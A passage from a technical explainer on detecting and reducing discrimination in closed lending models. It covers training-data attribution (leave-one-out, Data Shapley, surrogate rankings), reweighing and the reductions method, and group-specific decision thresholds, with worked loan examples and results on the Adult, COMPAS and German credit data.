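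Some train functions let the user fix the random seed, so both models start from the same parameters. This removes some of the noise, but the result may hold only for that seed. When Koh and Liang checked their estimates for the neural network, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting over, which a plain train function doesn't allow.

### Testing many examples at once

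Deleting examples in blocks produces a larger effect and needs fewer runs than deleting them one at a time. The Adult data divide into 100 blocks of about 452 people, so testing every block once takes 100 retrainings, or less than two minutes at Kim and colleagues' speed. Ten repeats of each would take less than 20 minutes. *GUDA* (2026), a paper about image generators, calls a model retrained without a group of examples the natural gold standard for measuring that group's effect.

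The blocks should be based on something that could have caused the bias, such as the branch, the year or the loan officer. If the bank forms them at random, each will contain roughly the same share of harmful examples, so none will stand out. When the bank finds a harmful block, it can split the block and test the parts, then repeat until the effects are too small to see.

Training on random subsets gets more information from each run. The bank trains many models, each on a random half of the data, and records how much each one discriminates. About half of the models will have been trained on any given example, so the difference in average discrimination between those models and the rest estimates the example's effect. In practice, the bank would fit a linear regression with one coefficient per example. If discrimination again varies by one point between runs, roughly 160,000 runs would estimate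 the effect of every example as precisely as 80,000 runs with and 80,000 without a single example estimate the effect of that one. At a second per run, that takes nearly two days.

The true number would be higher, because models trained on different halves vary more than models trained on the same data. The regression also assumes that the effects of examples add up, but they often don't. In the file of seven loans, deleting loan 7 did harm because it was the only approval of a black applicant. With ten similar approvals in the file, deleting loan 7 would probably have made little difference.

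### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out retraining can miss harmful examples that resemble each other. Suppose a bank's training data includes two identical, biased loan denials, and either one is enough to make the model discriminate. Deleting just one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both look harmless.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, solve this with Data Shapley, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages an example's contribution over all the subsets of the other examples that the bank could have started with:

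φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out example i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S, so each size gets equal weight. If V is 1 when the model discriminates and 0 when it doesn't, A and B each get a value of ½ and C gets 0.

The number of subsets doubles with each additional example, so Ghorbani and Zou use sampling. They shuffle the data, add the examples one at a time, retrain after each one and record how much the score changes. Then they average each example's contributions over many shuffles. On the Adult data, one complete shuffle requires as many retrainings as testing every example by leave-one-out. To save time, they stop retraining once the score is close to that of a model trained on all the data, and count the remaining examples in that shuffle as contributing nothing.

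Stopping early makes sense for accuracy, which tends to level off as data are added. It is riskier for discrimination, which can rise and fall, because a shuffle might reach the final level of discrimination by chance and stop just before a row that would have changed it.

Data Shapley treats the training algorithm as a black box and found mislabelled examples better than leave-one-out did. Ghorbani and Zou checked examples in order of their contribution to accuracy, lowest first, and soon found the mislabelled ones in all three datasets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was about as good as random checking for the other two models.

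Data Shapley can also value groups of examples. In a test on patient records from 22 British health centres, which valued each centre's records as a group, Nottingham's had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the best predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than those who didn't. A bank could compare its branches in the same way.

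An example's *Data Shapley* value depends on which other data are in the file, and *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) proposes averaging the values over many possible datasets. *Data Shapley* also gives an example's effect on small subsets as much weight as its effect on large ones, but a bank deciding what to delete from 45,222 records may not care how an example would affect a model trained on ten.

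| Approach | Retrainings on the Adult data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 45,222 to test every example once | One example's effect stands out from the noise |
| Blocks of 1% | 100 to test every block once | Harmful examples fall in the same blocks |
| Random subsets | Roughly 160,000 in the example above | Effects add up |
| Data Shapley | Up to 45,222 per shuffle | Effects in smaller datasets matter too |
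| Surrogate model | None to rank the examples; up to 100 to test deletions in steps of 1% | Both models depend on the same examples |

### Ranking examples with a different model

A surrogate is an open model that the bank trains on the same data as the closed one. The bank can calculate each training example's influence on the surrogate, delete the highest-ranked examples, and use the closed model's train function only to check the result.

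Kim and colleagues use linear regression as a surrogate for a neural network. They want to know whether a few biased labels could have determined the decision about a particular person. In linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights z depend only on people's features, so the labels with the largest weights, positive or negative, matter most. Kim and colleagues average this ranking with one based on which of the network's internal units respond to each person. They then change the highest-ranked labels, retrain the real network and check whether the decision flips.

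For the German credit data, they first tried every eligible label and found that changing one could flip the decision for 38 of 182 people. Their ranking found a suitable label for all 38 by trying at most a tenth of the candidates, while the same number of random tries succeeded for 17. If noise alone had caused the flips, random tries should have done about as well, so the ranking must contain real information. On the Adult data, where they could change up to 0.1% of the labels, the ranking succeeded for 44 of 200 people and random choice for 15. Kim and colleagues found that the two rankings worked better together than separately, but comparing internal units requires access to the network. Someone with only train and predict could use only the regression.

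*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) introduces FairShap, which also relies on a surrogate, though they describe the method as model-agnostic. FairShap calculates how much each training example contributes to the gap between groups in true positive rates, or to a combined gap in true and false positive rates. These contributions are Shapley values, but calculating them requires no retraining because there is an exact shortcut for k-nearest neighbours, a classifier that gives each person the most common label among the k most similar training examples.

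The shortcut sorts the training examples by distance from a test person and assigns each a value, starting with the farthest. Suppose k is 1, the test person should be approved, and the three training examples, from nearest to farthest, are an approval, a denial and an approval. The farthest gets 1/3, the denial gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1 because the classifier classifies this person correctly. FairShap averages such values over the test people in each group and compares the groups. The whole calculation took about 13 seconds for about 34,000 training examples from the Adult data.

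Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested deletion on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, with two protected attributes for each. They deleted the examples with the worst values, 0.5% at a time, until they had removed 15%, and retrained after every step. They compared five ways of ranking the examples on 50 random splits of the data, training 45,000 models in total. Deleting about 5% of the COMPAS data or 10% of the German data according to FairShap's rankings made the models significantly fairer. Influence functions did well on the Adult data but poorly on the other two.

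The values come from k-nearest neighbours, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver name gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, as the model for these datasets. The experiment is therefore evidence that a surrogate's ranking can carry over to a different kind of model. It is weaker evidence against influence functions, because decision trees don't have the smooth parameters that the formula needs, so the influence scores presumably came from a surrogate too.

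### When the ranking carries over

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver argue that the value of data should not depend on the learning algorithm. But Ghorbani and Zou think it should, since an example may be more important to one kind of model than another.

The answer probably depends on why an example is harmful. If a loan officer denied an applicant when nearly identical applicants all got loans, that label will mislead most models. Liu and colleagues' bias scores rely on the same idea, comparing people's labels without training any model. But an example may also matter because it shifts a borderline decision, and different models have different borderline cases.

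Koh and Liang provide evidence on both sides. They calculated influence for a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative does not exist. They kept the trained model but used a slightly rounded version of the loss in the influence formula. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects of deleting examples and retraining. However, the rounded loss was almost identical to the original.

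They also compared a large neural network with a support vector machine, both trained to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. Both models correctly classified the same picture of a fish. The support vector machine relied on training images with similar pixels, and among these the fish mostly helped and the dogs mostly hurt. The neural network had learned the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of the training images that helped it most were dogs. A surrogate that reproduces the closed model's decisions may therefore depend on different examples and rank the wrong ones first.

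The bank can test the surrogate's ranking directly with the closed model's train function. It can delete the 1% of examples that the surrogate ranks as most harmful, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from deleting random blocks of the same size. If deleting the top-ranked examples works no better than deleting random ones, the surrogate's ranking does not hold for the closed model.

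### What access to the internals adds

Someone with full access can skip retraining. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses the influence formula but replaces the error on a test case with a measure of the gap between groups. The method calculates the part that involves the Hessian once, then multiplies the stored result by each training example's gradient.

They then edit the model directly. They add up how the parameters are predicted to move if each of the most harmful examples were missing, and apply the total to the model's parameters. They choose how many examples to remove by checking the gap on separate validation data. Removing the influence of the 500 most harmful examples in the Adult data cut the demographic parity difference on the test data from 0.18 to 0.01. They measured this on the edited model, so the improvement holds even if retraining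 without those examples would have produced a somewhat different model.

This helps most when the model is too large to retrain. Sattigeri and colleagues also used the method on toxic-comment classifiers built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, and edited only small parts added to BERT. With a linear classifier on top, the gap between comments that mention Muslims and other comments fell from 0.246 to 0.011, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) fell from 58.4% to 57.1%.

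The method needs the training data, a twice-differentiable loss, a smooth version of the fairness measure, and an invertible Hessian. It also becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. The examples with the highest individual scores may largely duplicate each other, so Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score sets of examples in a way that favours variety. But they build their surrogate from the network's own gradients, so it can't be used with a closed model, and they designed the scores to credit examples that reduce uncertainty rather than to find wrong labels. Sattigeri and colleagues list models with inaccessible gradients as future work.

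## How else can retraining make a model fairer?

Deleting a training example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A milder repair keeps every example and changes how much each one counts, so a bank doesn't have to decide which of its past decisions were prejudiced. This method needs a train function that accepts weights, a predict function that returns decisions, and a column for the protected attribute. It doesn't need gradients or scores, so it works on many closed models that Verma and colleagues' method can't repair.

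### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, calculate one weight for each combination of group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. In the invented file of 100 loan decisions, half of the applicants are blue and the bank approved 40% of all applicants. Under independence, blue approvals would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the file. They actually make up 30%, so each one gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

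| Group and decision | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, approved | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Blue, denied | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Green, approved | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Green, denied | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted approval rate is now 20 / 50 = 40% in both groups. During training, a mistake about an approved green applicant counts three times as much as a mistake about an approved blue one.

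A model can approve two groups at different rates even when their approval rates in the training data are equal. A classifier typically approves anyone whose chance of approval, based on the weighted data, is above 50%. Suppose half of the blue applicants have high incomes and a weighted approval rate of 70%, while the other half have low incomes and a rate of 10%. Green applicants have a rate of 40% at every income. Both groups average 40%, but a model that can distinguish blue applicants from green ones will approve half of the blue applicants and none of the green ones.

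Kamiran and Calders also work out the least accuracy that a perfectly accurate classifier must give up to narrow the gap, if the total number of approvals stays the same:

loss of accuracy = 2 × P(blue) × P(green) × reduction in the gap

To close the gap of 0.4 in the 100 loans, the classifier has to disagree with the bank on a fraction 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of them, or 20 loans. It has to deny 10 blue applicants whom the bank approved and approve 10 green applicants whom the bank denied. As in Wick and colleagues' argument, this counts as a loss only because the bank's own decisions are the standard.

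### When the train function takes no weights

If the train function accepts only features and labels, the bank can get a similar effect by changing how often each row appears. In the simplest version, Kamiran and Calders draw rows at random, allowing repeats, from each combination of group and label until that combination reaches its weighted number. For the 100 loans, they would draw 20 blue approvals, 30 blue denials, 20 green approvals and 30 green denials.

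Copying rows avoids the randomness of these draws. To match the ratio of the four weights, the bank could include 8 copies of each blue approval, 18 of each blue denial, 24 of each green approval and 9 of each green denial. The proportions are then exact, but the file grows from 100 rows to 1,200. Training takes longer, and some algorithms have settings that depend on the number of rows, such as the smallest group of cases that a decision tree may split off.

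Preferential sampling, which Verma and colleagues compared with their own repair, copies and removes the most borderline rows first, on the theory that prejudice matters most in close cases. Finding those rows requires scores, which can come from a surrogate model. Kamiran and Calders used a simple probabilistic classifier for this, whichever kind of model they trained afterwards. On the Adult data, preferential sampling reduced the gap between men and women from 17.9 percentage points to 0.1 for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For a decision tree, the gap fell from 16.5 points to 3.3, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Dropping the sex column instead left the tree's gap at 16.7 points. Reweighing also reduced discrimination, but with a worse trade-off against accuracy than preferential sampling.

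### Adjusting the weights after each training run

Reweighing sets the weights once, from the data. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) keep adjusting the weights until the model's decisions satisfy the fairness requirement.

They begin with an assumption about how labels become biased. Every applicant has an unbiased label that nobody recorded. The person who made the recorded decision tried to be accurate but had a bias, so the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as that amount of bias allows. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It then follows that

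P(unbiased label) ∝ P(recorded label) × exp(Σ λₖcₖ)

Here cₖ expresses the kth fairness requirement, and λₖ is a number that depends on how strong the bias was. Training on the recorded labels with suitable weights is therefore equivalent to training on the unbiased labels, although with a slightly different mix of applicants. Nobody knows the λs in advance, so the method finds them by trial. For demographic parity, it goes like this:

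1. Set λ to 0 for each group and train a model with equal weights.
2. Subtract the overall approval rate from each group's approval rate.
3. Multiply this difference by a step size and subtract the result from the group's λ.
4. Give the group's approvals a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its denials a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If the first model reproduces the 100 loan decisions, its approval rate is 0.4 overall and 0.2 for green applicants. With a step size of 1, the green λ becomes 0.2. Green approvals get a weight of 0.55 and green denials 0.45, and these weights are swapped for blue applicants. The next model should have a smaller gap in approval rates, and the weights move further apart until the gap closes. When someone belongs to several protected groups, the method adds their λs, so it can handle race and sex together.

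Jiang and Nachum tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets and four definitions of fairness. It had the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 combinations. On the Adult data, the violation of demographic parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the violation fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Whether that increase is harmful depends on how many of the recorded labels were wrong, which can't be determined from the data.

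One test used handwritten digits, for which the right labels were known. The researchers relabelled a random 20% of the training images as 2s, then required the model to answer "2" for 10% of images, which was the true rate. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.2% with no repair, 96.2% with the method, and 97.9% for a model trained on the right labels. This is good evidence that weights can undo label bias when someone knows what the unbiased rate should be. A bank that requires equal approval rates assumes that unbiased decisions would have produced them. If that assumption is wrong, the method moves the model away from the right answers.

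### Changing feature values

Weights leave the recorded features and labels alone. Zhu, Bian and You (2025), in *FairSHAP*, replace some of the feature values. Their method starts with a trained model and measures how much the model's output for each person changes when the protected attribute changes. It has four steps:

1. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label.
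2. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the change in output, using the matched person as the baseline. These contributions are Shapley values for features instead of training examples.
3. If a feature's contribution is 0.05 or more, replace its value with the matched person's value.
4. Do this for both groups, then retrain on the altered data.

The train function doesn't need to accept weights, and the new model takes applicants' data as they are.

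Zhu and colleagues tested FairSHAP on five datasets with XGBoost, an implementation of gradient boosting. With sex as the protected attribute, the average change in output on the German credit data fell from 0.079 to 0.024 after the method altered 1.6% of the training data. On the Adult data, it fell from 0.032 to 0.027, and the demographic parity difference fell from 0.181 to 0.156, after the method altered 0.12% of the training data. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points or less in both cases.

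The change in output is a weak test because dropping the protected attribute always reduces it to zero. The gap between groups is more informative, and FairSHAP did not always reduce it more than dropping the attribute did. In the COMPAS data, dropping sex reduced the demographic parity difference from 0.155 to 0.108, while FairSHAP reduced it to 0.133. Dropping race increased the difference from 0.144 to 0.207, while FairSHAP reduced it to 0.134. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap in average scores is at most the average change in output plus a measure of how much the groups' other features differ. FairSHAP targets the change in output, so a large gap can remain if the groups differ in income or education.

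Large datasets are also a problem. Matching everyone in the Adult data means comparing 16,192 women with 32,650 men, or about 529 million pairs, and computing the Shapley values takes many more calls to the predict function. Zhu and colleagues found that FairSHAP's advantage over replacing values at random was smaller on larger datasets.

### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues' method also retrains with new weights, but it has a guarantee about both accuracy and fairness. They call the method a reduction because it turns a problem that an ordinary train function can't solve into a series of problems that it can solve.

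For demographic parity, the bank wants the most accurate model that satisfies a constraint:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

The limit ε is the largest difference that the bank will accept between a group's approval rate and the overall rate. An ordinary train function minimises error and has no place for a constraint. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained problems, adds the constraint to the error as a penalty:

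L = error + Σ λₖ × (differenceₖ − ε)

Each group has two terms in the sum, one for an approval rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Each λ is the weight on the penalty for breaking one constraint, and it cannot be negative.

The solution is the balance point of a game between two players. One chooses a model to minimize L, and the other chooses the λs, up to a fixed total, to maximize it. If the model breaks a constraint, the second player can increase L by raising the matching λ. The first player therefore does best with an accurate model that meets, or nearly meets, the constraints.

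In practice, a program plays both sides:

1. Start with equal λs. The penalties for too high and too low a rate cancel out, so the train function returns an ordinary model.
2. Get the model's decisions on the training data and measure each group's difference from the overall rate.
3. Multiply each λ by a factor that grows exponentially with how far the model exceeds that limit, then rescale the λs to keep the total under the cap. This update is called exponentiated gradient.
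4. Turn the λs into a weight and a label for each training example, and retrain.
5. Repeat from step 2 until neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by deviating from their average choice so far.
6. Keep the models from all the rounds, and pick one at random for each new applicant.

Steps 1 to 4 require a train function that accepts weights and a predict function that returns yes or no. Fairlearn, a Python library that includes the method, also requires only these two functions from the underlying model. The bank needs the protected attribute for training but not for decisions about new applicants.

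### One round with the 100 loans

The ordinary model approves too many blue applicants, so the λs add a cost of, say, 0.2 to every blue approval. The costs for the two groups have to balance:

P(blue) × cost for blue + P(green) × cost for green = 0

The groups are the same size, so the penalty for each green approval is reduced by 0.2. As in ordinary training, a decision that contradicts the recorded label also adds a penalty of 1. The new label is the decision with the lower total penalty, and the new weight is the difference between the two totals.

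| Group and recorded decision | Cost of approving | Cost of denying | New weight | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, approved | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Approved |
| Blue, denied | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Denied |
| Green, approved | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Approved |
| Green, denied | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Denied |

With these weights, the approval rate in the training data is 24 / 48 = 50% for blue applicants and 12 / 44 = 27% for green ones, so the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 23. If the next model still favours blue applicants, the method raises the cost again. At a cost of about 0.42, both weighted rates would be 38%. The method may not stop there, because it measures the model's decisions rather than the weighted labels.

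If the train function doesn't accept weights, the bank can copy rows instead, as before. Here the weights are in the ratio 2:3, so the bank can use two copies of each lower-weight row and three of each higher-weight row. The weights in later rounds are less convenient, so it is easier to draw rows at random in proportion to their weights, though this adds some noise to every round.

The labels stay the same in this round, but an extra cost above 1 would change some of them. If approving a blue applicant costs an extra 1.5, denying one whom the bank approved costs only 1, so the new label is "denied" with a weight of 0.5. Jiang and Nachum object that this could amount to training on falsified data, which the law may prohibit. They make the same objection to repairs that change features, which would include FairSHAP, and prefer their own method because it changes only weights. A bank can check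 whether the objection applies by comparing the labels that the program passes to the train function with the recorded ones.

### Deciding with a random mixture

The method returns a mixture of models because a single model may not meet the limit exactly. Suppose one model's approval rate is 10 points higher for blue applicants, and another's is 5 points higher for green ones. If the bank uses the first model for a random third of applicants and the second for the rest, the expected gap is zero.

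However, identical applicants can now get different decisions. If the two models disagree about a pair of identical people, the pair has a 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%, chance of getting different decisions. A pair test such as Themis would count some of these differences as discrimination, although the protected attribute did not cause them. In Fairlearn, submitting the same applicant twice can produce different decisions. A fixed random seed makes the decisions reproducible, but one of two identical applicants may still get the worse decision by chance.

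The bank also has to store every model that might be picked. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default, so there could be dozens. Each decision uses only one model, so the computation per applicant needn't increase, but a customer of a hosted service has to keep all the models available.

Grid search produces a single model instead of a mixture. The bank trains one model for each of a range of costs for blue approvals and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Agarwal and colleagues found that grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data but performed almost the same as the full method on test data. Grid search becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups, it covers three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Trying ten values per dimension would require training 1,000 models for demographic parity and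 a million for equalized odds.

### What the guarantee assumes

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture is almost as accurate on new applicants as the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraint. For most kinds of model, the gap in accuracy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The margin on the fairness constraint depends on each group's size, and is about ten times as wide for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

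The proof assumes that the train function returns the model with the lowest weighted error in its family. Real algorithms usually minimise a smoother measure of error and only get close to that minimum. A closed train function could also switch between kinds of model from one call to the next, or ignore the weights. The bank can check whether the weights are ignored by giving every denial a weight near zero. If the weights work, the resulting model should approve almost everyone.

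The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that new applicants resemble past ones. It covers demographic parity, equalized odds and many related definitions, but not calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group.

The proof's limit on the number of rounds is very loose. For demographic parity it is

16B² × ln(2 × number of groups + 1) / ν²

where B is the cap on the λs and ν is the tolerance for stopping. Two groups, a cap of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01 give about 26 million rounds. In *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, a worked example with race as the protected attribute, the method called the train function 29 times. Even so, the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists slow convergence and the expense of repeated retraining among the method's drawbacks. At one second per run, 29 runs take half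 a minute, but a model that takes a day to train would take a month.

### Experiments with the reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and COMPAS data, a study of law students who took the bar exam, and a Dutch census. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, so the train function did not meet the assumption in their proof. They trained on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest, repeating this with limits from 0.001 to 0.1.

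The reductions method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical error. Reweighing gave good accuracy for the gap it achieved, but that gap was often substantial. Relabelling the cases closest to the decision boundary often gave a worse trade-off than other methods. Changing thresholds after training brought the gap close to zero, though sometimes with more errors than the reductions method made at a similar gap. For almost every method, large reductions in the gap caused little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where errors increased the most.

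These experiments do not show whether the reductions method is better than Jiang and Nachum's. Jiang and Nachum's paper, which came later, compares their method with others, including a Lagrangian method that did poorly, raising the error rate on the Adult data to 20.5% for demographic parity. But that method builds a smoothed constraint into the training itself, while the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues calls an unmodified train function with new weights, so the result is little evidence about the reductions method.

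The original method handles only yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two categories.

### Searching for a fairer model

Many train functions have hyperparameters, settings that the user chooses before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the size of a neural network's layers. Two models with different settings can be equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. A bank can therefore train a model with each combination of settings and measure the accuracy and gap of each on validation data kept out of training. It discards a model if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. It then picks the remaining model whose trade-off it prefers.

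This requires no weights or changes to the data. The bank needs the protected attribute only for people in its validation data, so it can search for a fairer model even if it knows the race of only a small sample of applicants.

The search can only find models that the train function can produce. Verma and colleagues in effect ran a search of this kind when they trained 240 models for each task. Without any repair, even the least discriminating of the 240 had an individual discrimination of 4.7% on average. All of these models received the protected attribute, and none of the settings that were varied discouraged its use. A search is more likely to help if it also covers the choice of features or the weights.

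A long search will also find models that look fair by luck. Suppose the validation data contain 500 people from each group, about 40% of whom are approved. The measured gap then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) = 0.03. If 240 models all had a true gap of 0.10 and their measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 0.01. In practice the effect is smaller, because the models are all tested on the same applicants and their errors are therefore related. The bank still needs a third set of data, not used in training or selection, to measure the gap of the model it picks.

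*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for the weights. With two groups and two labels, there are only four weights to choose. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights between 0 and 2 and trains models with each set. It keeps the sets with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, then creates new sets by mixing the survivors and making small random changes. It scores each set on ten different splits of the data, which requires ten training runs. A search with 100 sets over 50 generations would take about 51,000 runs, or 14 hours at one second each.

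Saini and colleagues compared the evolved weights with those from Kamiran and Calders' formula and with equal weights on eleven datasets. The evolved weights gave better trade-offs on the largest number of datasets when the goal was demographic parity. The benefit was smaller when the goal was to equalise the rate at which the model wrongly rejects people in each group. The comparison favours the evolved weights, because Saini and colleagues tried many sets and picked the best results by their scores on the test data, while the formula produces only one set.

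### Recent comparisons

These methods have no general ranking, and Defrance and colleagues argue that they can't have one, because what counts as bias depends on the setting. They also point out that researchers mostly compare new methods with a small set of older ones, many of them from 2016 to 2019. The FairSHAP experiments, for example, include neither reweighing nor the reductions method.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared repairs made before, during and after training, using synthetic records in place of real ones. A program generates these records from the real data and adds enough noise that no single person's data has much effect on the result, a property called differential privacy. A vendor that won't share its real training data might agree to share records like these. Any repair that uses only the synthetic records preserves the privacy guarantee.

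Across four datasets and three kinds of classifier, reweighing reliably reduced the gap between groups but often made the models less accurate. The reductions method reduced the gap less but kept accuracy close to that of an unrepaired model trained on the same records. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reweighing left large gaps. Noise in the synthetic data may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a bank that has only synthetic records can't rely on results from real data. Two methods that adjust decisions after training often had the best trade-offs in this comparison.

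Reducing one kind of unfairness can increase another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests several repairs, including reweighing and Fairlearn's version of the reductions method. Repairs that reduced one of the paper's two measures of unfairness tended to increase the other. After repairing a model for demographic parity, a bank should therefore also measure equalized odds.

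A repair that helps one group can also harm another. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found this pattern in a study of eight repairs for data in tables. In the example of the 100 loans, reweighing raises the weighted approval rate for green applicants from 20% to 40% and lowers the rate for blue applicants from 60% to 40%. Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing this way because they assumed that a bank has a limited number of loans to give. A bank that can lend more could leave the blue weights at 1 and give green approvals a weight of 3 and green denials a weight of 0.5. Both weighted rates would then be 60%. No blue applicant's decision would need to change, but the bank would make 50% more loans. It would lose money if its original denials were sound.

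## What can be repaired when the model cannot be retrained?

A customer with access only to the predict function can't change the model but can adjust its outputs. A bank, for example, sends an applicant's details to a vendor's model, gets a score, and applies its own correction before making a decision. It fits the correction using past applicants' scores from the model and their protected attribute. Some corrections also need true outcomes, such as whether each borrower repaid.

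### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, also showed how to achieve it by post-processing. Suppose a bank runs a closed model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and half of each group repaid.

| Score | Blue, repaid | Blue, defaulted | Green, repaid | Green, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
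| Below 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 35 |

If the bank approves everyone above 0.7, it approves 60% of the blue borrowers who repaid and only 30% of the green ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for everyone changes these figures to 80% and 60%, so a gap remains. With a different rule for each group, the bank can close it:

| Goal | Blue applicants approved | Green applicants approved | Repayers approved (blue, green) | Defaulters approved (blue, green) |
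|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.7 | Above 0.7 | 30, 15 | 5, 5 |
| Demographic parity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.7, plus a random 60% of those from 0.5 to 0.7 | 30, 24 | 5, 11 |
| Equal opportunity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.5 | 30, 30 | 5, 15 |
| Equalized odds | A random 75% of those above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 30, 30 | 15, 15 |

The random choice in the second row is needed only because the example has three score bands. With finer scores, the bank could set the green threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 instead. Equal opportunity also needs just one fixed threshold per group.

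Equalized odds usually does require making some decisions at random. The model separates repayers from defaulters better among blue applicants, so any threshold that approves 60% of the blue repayers lets through fewer defaulters than the green rule does. To equalise both rates, the bank has to make its blue decisions worse, approving the same number of blue repayers as before but three times as many blue defaulters. In general, an equalized odds rule cannot be more accurate for any group than for the one the score serves worst.

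Randomizing also makes the rule work when the model returns only decisions. The bank solves a small linear program to choose four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of group and original decision. In the example, it could approve all the green applicants whom the model approves and a random 43% of those the model denies. That again approves 30 green repayers, but about 24 green defaulters instead of 15, because the bank can't tell which denied applicants came close to approval.

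*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extends this to models with more than two categories. For each group, the method calculates the probability of changing each predicted category to each other one. It needs only predicted labels, true labels and the protected attribute. The bank must then draw each decision at random using these probabilities. If it always takes the most likely category instead, it loses the fairness guarantee and may end up with the model's original decisions.

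Putzel and Lee made 936 such corrections on synthetic data with three categories. When they minimised the total number of errors, 30% of the corrected classifiers never predicted at least one of the categories. Giving rare combinations of group and category equal importance reduced that share to 0.2%, but made the classifiers somewhat less accurate overall. The method works best when the data contain many people for each group and category.

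### What a lender gives up

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of these rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. Their imaginary lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
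|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have. Demographic parity reversed this. The profit figures are only illustrative because default is defined so broadly. At a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for the best interest rates, about 18% of people default on some account but only about 2% default on a particular new loan.

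Hardt and colleagues see the lender's lost profit as a useful incentive. With one threshold for everyone, a group that the score predicts badly gets fewer loans, and its members can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of bad predictions and can reduce it by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option. If the original score is close to the best possible one, the corrected rule is close to the best rule that satisfies the fairness requirement, but for weaker models, correcting the outputs can be far from optimal.

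### Thresholds in eight evaluations

Fairlearn's version of this method is called ThresholdOptimizer. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested it in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, healthcare, education and a collection of benchmark datasets. Each evaluation used two or three kinds of model, which gave 21 combinations of model and data. These are the results when the goal was demographic parity:

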